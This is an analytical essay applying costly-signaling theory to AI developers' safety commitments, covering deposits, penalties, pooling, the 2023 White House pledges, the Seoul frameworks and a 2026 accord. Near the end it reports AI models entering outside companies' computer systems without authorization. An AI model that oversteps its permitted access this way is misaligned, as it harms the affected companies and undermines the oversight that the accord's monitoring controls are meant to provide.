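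A cost can separate sincere developers from insincere ones if the sincere ones have a longer horizon. Safety efforts cost money now, while trust brings benefits over many years. Suppose trust brings in 10 a year, starting next year. A developer that values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's considers this worth 90 in total, while one that uses 60% considers it worth only 15. If the effort costs 40, only the more patient developer makes it. Both face the same cost, but they value the benefit differently. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Szamadó, 2019), a review of biological signaling, notes that differences in benefits can keep signals honest just as differences in costs can.

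Patience is a poor guide to sincerity, though. A developer may take safety seriously because it expects extremely powerful AI within a few years, which also gives it a short horizon. A patient but insincere developer may behave well for years while it waits for a better time to stop. Yoder finds this problem with rising powers. American observers could learn little from China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, because even a hostile China would have cooperated to avoid being contained while it was still weak. An AI developer that still depends on investors and regulators has a similar reason to cooperate.

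*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that a cost that seems large today may be tiny compared with what a country could gain once it has such AI. Similarly, a developer that expects AI to make it enormously rich could accept a cost now to gain trust, then abandon its precautions later.

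A promise can have a lower expected cost for a sincere developer because that developer is less likely to want to break it. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that fails a certain test, and breaking the promise would cost it 1,000. A sincere developer estimates a 4% chance that it will be tempted enough to break the promise despite that cost, while an insincere one estimates 10%. The expected cost is therefore 40 for the sincere developer and 100 for the insincere one, which are the same costs that 4 units of effort had in the earlier example.

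The gap between the two developers' chances of breaking the promise depends on what would tempt each of them. An insincere developer might break it for slightly better quarterly results, which a sincere one would not. But if both would break it as soon as a rival pulled ahead, the chances might be 30% for the sincere developer and 36% for the insincere one. Distinguishing itself would then cost the sincere developer 83 instead of 40.

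Developers can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Governments replace their decision-makers, and the people who stay can change their minds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a sincere developer will turn insincere before the temptation comes, and the same chance of the reverse. The chance of a broken promise becomes 5.2% for a developer that is sincere today and 8.8% for one that is insincere today. The penalty now has to be about 1,136 to deter the insincere developer, which gives the sincere one an expected penalty of about 59. Even then, outsiders have only identified the developers that are sincere today, and one in five of those will have turned insincere by the time the temptation comes.

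### Rich and poor developers

Differences in wealth complicate this, because the same expense is a bigger sacrifice for a small company than for a large one. Suppose each unit of effort is half as burdensome for a rich developer as in the original example, and twice as burdensome for a poor one. Being believed is still worth 100 to every developer.

| Developer | Cost of each unit | Most effort it would make |
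|---|---|---|
| Sincere and rich | 5 | 20 |
| Insincere and rich | 12.5 | 8 |
| Sincere and poor | 20 | 5 |
| Insincere and poor | 50 | 2 |

If outsiders require 4 units, everyone except the insincere poor developer will make the effort. If they require 6, only the two rich developers will, so outsiders find out who is rich. They can exclude the insincere rich developer by requiring 9, but the sincere poor developer will then look exactly like the insincere ones.

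Spence's 1981 paper describes the same problem in education, where costs can depend on family income as well as ability. Talented people who find school expensive get less of it, and employers who judge by schooling underpay them. The loss to these people can be large even if schooling is an accurate signal on average.

Outsiders can correct for wealth if they know how wealthy each developer is. In this example, they could require between 8 and 20 units from rich developers and between 2 and 5 from poor ones. In practice, they would compare a developer's safety spending with its revenue or its total computing power. Outsiders know roughly how much money the largest developers have, but not always how much of their staff and computing power goes to safety.

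The burden also varies for reasons other than wealth. A month's delay may do little harm to a developer with a comfortable lead, while the same delay could lose a developer that is slightly behind its best customers. The leader's delay would then be weaker evidence of sincerity.

### When every developer does the same thing

Separation is only one possible outcome in the original example. Suppose again that 30 of 100 developers are sincere, and that the benefit of being trusted is proportional to outsiders' belief that a developer is sincere, so a belief of 0.30 is worth 30. If nobody makes any visible effort, every developer gets 30. This pooling outcome can last if outsiders would see effort as a publicity stunt and trust a developer no more for making it. Since nobody makes the effort, outsiders never see evidence that they are wrong. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they should conclude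 from effort, because effort has zero probability in this outcome.

Developers could also pool at a low but positive level. If outsiders expect 1 unit from everyone and distrust those who do less, an insincere developer will also do 1 unit, because it costs 25 and the trust is worth 30. Developers can pool this way at levels up to 1.2 units.

In 1987 the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a test for ruling out outcomes that depend on unreasonable beliefs. Under this test, the receiver of an unexpected signal considers which kind of sender could gain from it, given the response most favorable to the sender. Suppose developers are pooled at no effort and one of them makes 3 units of effort. An insincere developer would end up with at most 100 − 75 = 25, less than the 30 it already has, while a sincere one could end up with 70. Outsiders should therefore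 conclude that the developer is sincere. Every sincere developer then wants to make the effort, so the pool can't be sustained.

The criterion rules out every pool in this example, as well as separation that takes more units than necessary. If outsiders require 6 units, a sincere developer could make 5 and point out that no insincere developer would pay 125 for a reward of 100. The same argument applies to any requirement above 4 units, the lowest level that separates the two types. Economists call separation at that level the Riley outcome.

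Sincere developers don't always benefit from separation. If 70 of the 100 developers were sincere, each would get 70 in the pool with no effort, but separation would leave a sincere developer with only 60. The pool still breaks up, because a sincere developer can make 2 units of effort and, if outsiders believe it, end up with 80. When the other sincere developers follow, outsiders realize that whoever is still making no effort is insincere. The insincere developers then copy the 2 units, because that leaves them with 50 instead of nothing, and the sincere ones have to go up to 4. Everyone would have been better off if nobody had started. Some theorists therefore doubt that the pool should be ruled out in such cases and have proposed tests that allow it.

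The criterion also assumes that outsiders reason carefully about a signal they have never seen before, which people who learn by trial and error may not do. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, had four learning algorithms play simple signaling games repeatedly. The algorithms reliably settled on strict separating equilibria, in which each player would do worse by changing its behavior. But they also settled on strict pooling equilibria, and in games with several of these, the result for three of the algorithms could depend on where they started. If AI companies and their audiences learn in a similar way, companies that start out publishing similar safety statements could keep doing so even though separation is possible.

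### Does an honest signal have to hurt?

Spence's model can seem to show that a signal is credible because the honest sender suffers for it. Biologists argued about this idea for a long time. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed what was later called the handicap principle, which holds that signals such as a peacock's tail are reliable because they are costly to produce. The idea became widely accepted after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he said supported it.

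Penn and Számadó argue that a difference in costs, not waste, keeps signals honest in Grafen's model. A larger ornament costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, the same kind of cost gap that Spence used. The high-quality male invests as much as is worth his while and has no reason to waste anything. Penn and Számadó conclude that the costs honest signalers bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), Számadó, Zachar and colleagues then showed mathematically that an honest signal can cost the sender any amount. The cost can even be negative, meaning that the sender would benefit from the signal even if the receiver didn't respond.

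Likewise, if the sincere developer in the example valued each unit of safety at 25 instead of 15, its effort would cost it nothing on balance. The signal would be just as credible, because copying 4 units would still cost the insincere developer 100. If the sincere developer valued each unit at 30, it would make the effort even when nobody was watching.

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. Each sender was randomly assigned high or low quality and chose between a weak and a strong signal. A receiver who saw only the signal decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. All senders wanted the prize, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to a high-quality sender or withholding it from a low-quality one.

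In some versions of the game, the strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weak one, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. In other versions, the difference was the same for both types of sender, either zero or 1,500 forints, and theory predicted that receivers would learn nothing from the signal. The experimenters also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the strong signal, got it free or received 100 forints for sending it.

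The cost gap affected honesty much more than the price honest senders paid. When there was a gap, communication was very honest even if high-quality senders were paid to signal. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the experimenters varied the honest senders' price by only 200 forints, while the gap was 1,300. Still, signals worked even when they cost honest senders nothing, contrary to what the handicap principle predicts.

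A safety measure can be informative even if it cost the developer nothing, since the developer may have wanted it anyway. To show that the measure is uninformative, a critic would have to show that it would also have cost little for a developer that didn't care about safety. This is harder to find out, because outsiders can at best see what the measure cost the developer that adopted it, not what it would have cost a different kind of developer.

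### Why reassurance is expensive

Yoder agrees that a signal needs to be costly only to a dishonest sender, but finds that governments trying to show they are harmless often have no signal that costs an honest sender little. He compares this kind of reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a government tries to show that it is willing to fight. Publicly vowing to fight is a serious risk for a leader who is bluffing, because backing down would be embarrassing, but a leader who really will fight loses nothing by it.

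A peaceful country that wants to reassure a neighbor has fewer options. If it cuts its army, it becomes more vulnerable to every other country. An arms control treaty is convincing only if it favors the other side, because a hostile country would sign one that favored itself. Peaceful countries are therefore reluctant to send strong signals, and hostile ones can easily copy weak signals.

A developer that delays a model to show it is careful may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whether or not the developer is sincere. Suppose this exposure to rivals adds 15 to the cost of each unit of effort for both kinds of developer, raising it from 10 to 25 for the sincere one and from 25 to 40 for the insincere one. The lowest level of effort that separates them then costs the sincere developer about 63 instead of 40. If the exposure adds 75, the unit costs are 85 and 100, and separation costs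 the sincere developer 85. Separation is still possible, but it leaves the sincere developer with little to gain from being believed.

Yoder compares the signals that scholars have proposed, and says that how often governments use each kind is an empirical question. The finding may also apply to only some of what developers do. Delaying a release gives rivals a chance to gain ground, while letting an outside group inspect the company's test results might not. Signals that don't weaken a developer's competitive position should cost sincere developers less, provided they would still be expensive for insincere ones.

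### Spending that buys trust but not safety

A signal can perfectly separate sincere developers from insincere ones without making any AI system safer. In Spence's basic model of education as a signal, workers learn nothing useful, and the more productive ones pay for education only to distinguish themselves. Spence points out in his 1981 paper that this signaling redistributes income without creating any.

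If effort has no effect on safety, the 100 developers are worse off in total when the sincere ones use it to set themselves apart. When no developer makes the effort, each gets trust worth 30, for a total of 3,000. When the 30 sincere developers make it, they each get trust worth 100, which also totals 3,000, but together they spend 1,200 to get it. Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* uses Spence's model to show that a free market can produce too much information, because the information may be worth less to society than it costs.

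The information that signaling provides can also be worth the cost. In another version of Spence's model, the two groups are suited to different jobs, so sorting them raises total output. A government with only a few inspectors could similarly use the signal to send them to the developers that need watching. If this prevented more than 1,200 worth of harm, the signaling would be worth the cost even though it made no model safer directly.

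Many visible safety efforts probably do make models safer, but it is hard to tell how much. Spence notes that education can look the same from the outside whether it makes people more productive or only identifies people who were already more productive. Telling which is true would require knowing how productive each group would be with the other group's education. Similarly, if the developers that test the most have the fewest accidents, the tests may be preventing accidents, or those developers may be more careful in general.

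Developers also have a reason to spend on safety work that outsiders notice. A long public report may earn more trust than a repair to an internal monitoring system that does more to prevent accidents. Spence considers taxing education to discourage people from getting too much of it as a signal, though he finds that some signaling is useful when education has real value. A tax on safety work is unlikely, but customers and regulators can decide which kinds of safety work they reward.

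If visible effort improves safety, a government may prefer a pooling outcome, in which sincere and insincere developers make the same effort. When 4 units of effort separates the two groups, the 30 sincere developers make 120 units in total and the 70 insincere ones make none. A law requiring 4 units from all 100 developers would produce 400. Outsiders would no longer learn who is sincere, but the developers least likely to take precautions voluntarily would have to take some.

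Spence also describes a less wasteful way to sort people. A worker who knows they are productive can accept low pay at first in return for higher pay once the employer has seen how productive they are. A less productive worker would turn down this offer because the higher pay would never come. A developer could likewise deposit a large sum that it gets back only if it keeps its safety promises. A sincere developer would expect to get most of its money back, so the deposit would cost it little. This would work only if someone could check whether the developer had kept its promises.

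## Four ways to attach a cost to a commitment

A developer can attach a cost to a commitment in four ways. It can put down a refundable deposit, spend money that it will never get back, agree to keep paying for years, or make its promise so publicly that breaking it would be humiliating. Political scientists developed the usual classification of these costs while studying how governments judge each other's threats and promises when no court can enforce them.

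*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders *sink costs* when they do something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops. They *tie their hands* when they create a cost that they will incur only if they fail to follow through, usually because voters would punish them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) pointed out that these signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Those two differences allow four combinations, and researchers had mostly grouped the other two with Fearon's.

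| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Sender pays later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost. The upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year, is an installment cost. Bomb shelters for civilians are a reducible cost. They waste money if peace lasts, but they save lives in a war, so a government that has built them has less to lose by fighting.

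Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. A developer that hires an outside laboratory to test its models pays to set up the arrangement and then pays a fee every year. If it has announced the arrangement, it will also be embarrassed if it cancels.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four types to AI in CSET's 2023 brief. The brief's definition of a costly signal requires a penalty for not following through, so it fits only tying hands and reducible costs.

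### Who would turn the promise down?

A promise separates sincere developers from insincere ones only if the insincere ones prefer not to make it. Take a promise to delay any model that fails a certain safety test, and suppose again that being believed is worth 100 to any developer. A sincere developer would delay such a model anyway, so it loses nothing by promising. An insincere one would gain by releasing the model, and would gain the same amount whether or not it had promised. If it promises and then releases the model, it keeps the benefit of having been believed but incurs a penalty. The table shows the insincere developer's payoffs, with its best option in bold.

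| Gain from releasing the model | Penalty for breaking the promise | Makes no promise | Promises and delays | Promises and releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80 | 150 | 100 | **170** |
| 150 | 120 | **150** | 100 | 130 |
| 90 | 80 | 90 | 100 | **110** |
| 90 | 120 | 90 | **100** | 70 |

Outsiders can tell the developers apart only when the gain is 150 and the penalty is 120, because the insincere developer stays silent only in that case. In general, it stays silent only when the gain and the penalty are both larger than the value of being believed. When the gain is 90 and the penalty is 120, the insincere developer makes the promise and keeps it. Outsiders then don't learn who is sincere, but the risky model stays off the market, which may matter more to them.

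Patell and Guest reach a more pessimistic conclusion about governments. In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and AI is about to give it an overwhelming military advantage. A rival hears its promise of restraint and decides whether to attack first. An attack would cost each side *c*. An aggressive United States would gain *V* by using its advantage, minus a penalty *m* if it had promised not to.

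An aggressive government always makes the promise, because staying silent would lead the rival to attack. A penalty of at least *V* will make it keep the promise, but the rival still can't tell whether the government is aggressive. For the promise to separate the two types, Patell and Guest have to assume that an aggressive government would also lose some amount *r* by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. Separation then requires *r* ≥ *c* and *m* ≥ *V* + *c*, so that the aggressive government would rather fight now than make the promise.

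A developer that makes no promise may lose some customers and recruits, but it stays in business and can release what it likes. Silence therefore harms it much less than it harms an aggressive government. This gives insincere developers more reason to stay silent, so a promise can more easily distinguish sincere developers from insincere ones.

### Spending now, or year after year

CSET lists large investments in testing facilities among the sunk costs for AI. Forgone revenue can also be a sunk cost. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but kept the model from the public. Withholding the model presumably cost Anthropic some revenue.

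If a sunk cost is *m*ₛ for a sincere developer and *m*ᵢ for an insincere one, it separates the two only if *m*ₛ < 100 < *m*ᵢ. Patell and Guest find that sunk costs can never separate restrained governments from aggressive ones, but they assume that the cost is the same for both, which leaves out the difference in cost that made education work as a signal for Spence's job applicants.

They also make an argument that applies even when there is a cost gap. An aggressive government gains more from being trusted because it plans to exploit the trust. Likewise, an insincere developer might value being believed at 130, while a sincere one values it at 100. To distinguish them, a sunk cost would have to be more than 130 for the insincere developer and less than 100 for the sincere one. Once a developer has spent the money, the expense gives it no reason to keep its word, though the public may be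 angrier at a broken promise if the developer wasted a lot of money on it.

With installment costs, the developer commits to future spending, for example by agreeing to pay outside auditors every year. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the chips in data centers. The condition for separation is the same as for sunk costs, except that each developer counts only the installments it expects to pay. This can reverse the cost gap, so that the sincere developer expects to pay more than the insincere one. If audits cost 20 a year for five years, a sincere developer will pay 100, while an insincere one that plans to cancel after the first year will pay only 20.

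Quek therefore distinguishes installments the sender can't escape, such as the upkeep of a base that would be even more expensive to dismantle, from installments it could stop paying. The second kind may need a penalty for stopping.

OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team had no such penalty. In July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A half-dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept this promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after making the pledge.

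It was hard to say exactly when OpenAI had fallen behind. According to one person cited by Quartz, the company never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. On the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year without breaking its word. In a later letter, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety work, not to that team in particular.

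Installments have an advantage over spending everything at once if outsiders can see the payments. Each payment gives them new evidence about the developer, and a missed one is a sign that something has changed.

### Penalties and deposits

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely. A developer that ties its hands risks committing itself to a bad rule. If the safety test turns out to be flawed, the developer will have to delay a harmless model or face the penalty for breaking its promise.

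Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, whichever signal they use. For tied hands, Yoder explains that a leader who will follow through loses nothing by staking as much as possible, so one who stakes only a little looks weak. Fearon acknowledged that this logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case. Applied to AI developers, the same logic suggests being suspicious of a company that could have attached a large penalty to its promise but chose a small one. But a sincere developer may also prefer a small penalty if it can't predict what its future models will be like.

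The penalty also depends on whether the audience wants to punish. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking a reassuring promise to another country than for backing down from a threat, or didn't punish them at all. Customers might similarly welcome a model that a developer had promised to delay. A developer can tie its hands more tightly by giving an outside body the power to block a release. This is close to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a measure that makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible.

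Where nobody would impose a large penalty, spending money may work better. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) considers a government that commits in advance to a rule about when it will "burn money", meaning spend it purely to send a message. The rule lets the government spend the smallest available amount, whereas without one it would have to spend enough to discourage imitators. Large audience costs are still better than burning money, but when they aren't feasible, burning money is better. A developer could similarly commit to paying for an outside review whenever its own tests found a certain kind of problem, though something would still have to hold it to that rule.

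Reducible costs lead to the same condition for separation as tying hands. An insincere developer that has deposited 120 faces the same choices as one that would owe 120 for breaking its promise. But someone else already holds the deposit, so the developer can't refuse to pay or go bankrupt first. The sincere developer does bear a small cost, because it can't use the money in the meantime. If it could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the deposit costs it 6 a year.

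A developer can also create a reducible cost by preparing to keep its promise. Quek compares this to packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. A developer that promises to guard its future models closely could build a secure data center now. It would have to pay for the building anyway to keep the promise, so it wastes much of the money only if it breaks the promise. The political scientists Altman and Quek (2024) conclude that down payments like this, along with moves that tilt the military balance, plausibly explain a great deal of what states do.

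CSET's examples of reducible costs include investments in more interpretable AI models, whose inner workings people can understand. Such an investment is a weaker signal than the secure data center if interpretable models are also easier to repair or sell, because an insincere developer would get its money back too.

Patell and Guest note that a government that deposits money to back a promise could wait until it got the money back and then break the promise the next day. They suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips in a foreign country, which the owner would operate remotely and the host could seize. A developer could similarly keep some of its chips in a data center whose operator had the right to cut it off.

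Someone also has to decide whether the developer has broken its promise. Patell and Guest describe a 2015 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear program. Under it, sanctions return automatically after a participant reports a serious violation, unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. A developer's deposit could work the same way: after a reported violation, the holder would keep it unless a panel voted to return it. This would help if the panel was reluctant to punish anyone, but it would also make it easier to punish a developer that had done nothing wrong.

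### Testing the four types on people

Quek tested all four types on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z didn't withdraw from a disputed territory. They also read that the threat carried one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". For the reducible cost, for example, X had already paid and would get everything back if it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

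| Type of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat significantly more credible than a free one. High installment costs didn't (*p* = 0.147), perhaps because people discount payments that are far off or may never happen. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other three types, the average rating was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though none of these differences was statistically significant. This roughly fits Fearon's reasoning about half-hearted signals.

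The comparison between types is less reliable than it looks, because the wording of the threats must also have affected their ratings. Even at a cost of 0, the four threats' ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Ratings for reducible costs rose steeply partly because they started low. At a cost of 2, a threat with a reducible cost still rated lower than a tying-hands threat with a cost of 0.

The participants were also judging a threat to fight, not a promise to be careful, and they had nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a game as senders and receivers. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but receivers backed down equally often whether or not they saw the signal. If outsiders treat developers' signals the same way, a sincere developer could sink costs to send a good signal and gain nothing from it.

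### When the gains or the people change

Any of these costs can stop working after the developer has made its commitment. One cause is Patell and Guest's power shift problem, in which the gain outgrows the penalty. The insincere developer that would gain 90 by releasing a model but incur a penalty of 120 makes the promise and intends to keep it. If the gain then rises to 150, it will release the model and accept the penalty.

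Gains can grow quickly in this industry. In May 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. A fixed penalty of $1 billion could ruin a small company, but it would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's valuation. A deposit of 1% of Anthropic's shares would be worth almost $10 billion, and its value would grow with the company. For governments, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time or choosing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

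The power shift problem is more extreme for governments. A country with an overwhelming advantage might no longer need to care what anyone else thinks, and might even take its deposit back by force. A government can still fine a company or seize its assets, unless AI makes the company too powerful or too useful to punish. Companies can also sign contracts that courts will enforce. So deposits and penalties are more practical for developers than for countries, as long as they grow with the developer.

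The people behind a promise can change, and so can their aims. This type shift problem limits how long others can rely on the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival relies on a promise of restraint only if the chance that the other side turns aggressive is at most *c*/*V*ᵦ, where *c* is the cost of a preventive war to the rival and *V*ᵦ is the harm it would suffer from a broken promise. Suppose that inspecting a developer costs a regulator 5 units and that a broken promise would cause 50 units of harm. The regulator should then rely on the promise only while the chance that the developer has turned insincere is at most 10%. If that chance grows by about 4 percentage points a year, the regulator can rely on the promise for two years but not three.

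This calculation assumes a developer that turns insincere will break its promise, which is true only if the penalty is too small to stop it. A large enough penalty deters whoever is in charge. Type shift therefore weakens sunk costs the most, because they can show what today's leaders are like but don't constrain their successors.

The Superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had listed several more departures, including the cofounder John Schulman. These departures look like a type shift, since people who cared about the pledge had left, but they may have been more a result of changed priorities than a cause, because the team's requests for chips had failed while its leaders were still there.

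Companies can change more abruptly than governments, because a board can replace a chief executive in a day and new investors can bring new demands. Employees who disagree may leave, which makes the change easier for outsiders to see. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. A president may fear looking weak to voters, while a company may treat a fine as an ordinary business expense.

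### Five questions to ask about a commitment

An outsider can use these questions on any safety commitment, including one that mixes several kinds of cost.

1. What does making it cost? This means money spent, revenue given up or property handed over by the time the developer makes the announcement. OpenAI's computing pledge would have been expensive to keep, but making it cost almost nothing.

2. Would it cost an insincere developer more? Someone who wanted every chip for new products would have found OpenAI's pledge more painful to keep than someone who valued the research. But this gap disappears if the developer can stop paying.

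3. Would anyone notice a breach? If outsiders catch only half of all breaches, a penalty of 120 deters no more than a certain penalty of 60. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends clear definitions and public verification for this reason. Google's framework requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In 2026, Google updated a system called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the ones for the earlier model applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. Outsiders had no easy way to tell whether Google had kept its commitment.

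4. What would a breach cost? The answer should include only penalties that somebody is able and willing to impose, and compare them with what the developer could gain at the time of the breach, which may be far more than it could gain today. OpenAI's pledge named no penalty, so the cost was whatever damage leaks and resignations might do.

5. Did anyone eligible decline? If nobody did, the result is a pooling outcome. OpenAI made its pledge alone, so there was no list of rivals that had turned down the same terms. Even when there is such a list, outsiders need to know why a company declined. It may have been planning to break the promise, or it may have been the only one that read the terms carefully and expected to be held to them.

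## Joint pledges to governments

When a government asks several developers to sign the same text, outsiders can see which developers signed and which didn't. OpenAI's computing pledge didn't allow that comparison.

But a pledge that everyone will sign usually can't demand much. Suppose three developers would bear costs of up to 5, 20 and 60 to sign a pledge. If the government enforces the pledge, it can get all three signatures only if the pledge costs each developer 5 or less. If it doesn't, it can ask for anything, because the least willing developer can sign the pledge and then ignore it. All three sign in both cases, which is a pooling outcome.

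### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

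The promises covered only future models more powerful than existing ones and were to last until laws on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

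The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Companies that signed earlier did better.

| Date of signing | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies passed automatically. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of them got zero. The average for that commitment is 17% in the study's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but the individual scores the study describes average 17%.

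A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret.

### Why compliance doesn't measure sincerity

An insincere developer will keep any promise to do what it already planned to do. The scores for individual indicators are some evidence of how often this might happen.

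| What the company promised | Companies that got the point (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Report uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the pledge named | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

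Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also how companies advertise. That point therefore says nothing about sincerity.

Suppose 20 of the 30 indicators cover things that large companies already do for business reasons, and the other 10 require a real sacrifice. A large insincere company would score 67% without changing anything, while a small sincere company that made all 10 sacrifices but had the staff for only 5 of the routine tasks would score 50%.

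Something like this may explain the gap between the first two groups of signatories. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To tell what the pledge changed, outsiders would need to know what each company would have done without it. Partly for this reason, the researchers recommend that companies report publicly on their actions six months after making a pledge.

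A score based on a company's own documents can also miss conduct that the company doesn't advertise. The researchers left out leaks and news reports, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other behavior contradicted it. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

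The promises that few companies kept are more useful for telling companies apart. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. An insincere company would have more to fear from this access than from writing a report on capabilities. Still, a company might grant access to win government customers.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

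At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

The promise to publish a framework had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. Many companies acted just before the deadline. Wildeford's newsletter article *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, along with an update from Google DeepMind. METR counted twelve published frameworks among twenty signatories, a compliance rate of 60%.

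That rate covers only the promise that is cheaper to keep. Keeping the promise to withhold a dangerous model could be extremely expensive, but outsiders can hardly assess compliance. The developer helps set the thresholds, runs most of the tests and has to act only if a model crosses a threshold. Until then, its record doesn't show whether it would withhold the model.

### The White House accord of 2026

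The accord of September 29, 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents too. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll from earlier in September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

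The signatories besides President Trump were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four steps the text asks of each company:

1. Set up internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
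2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Give an independent committee of the board of directors the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

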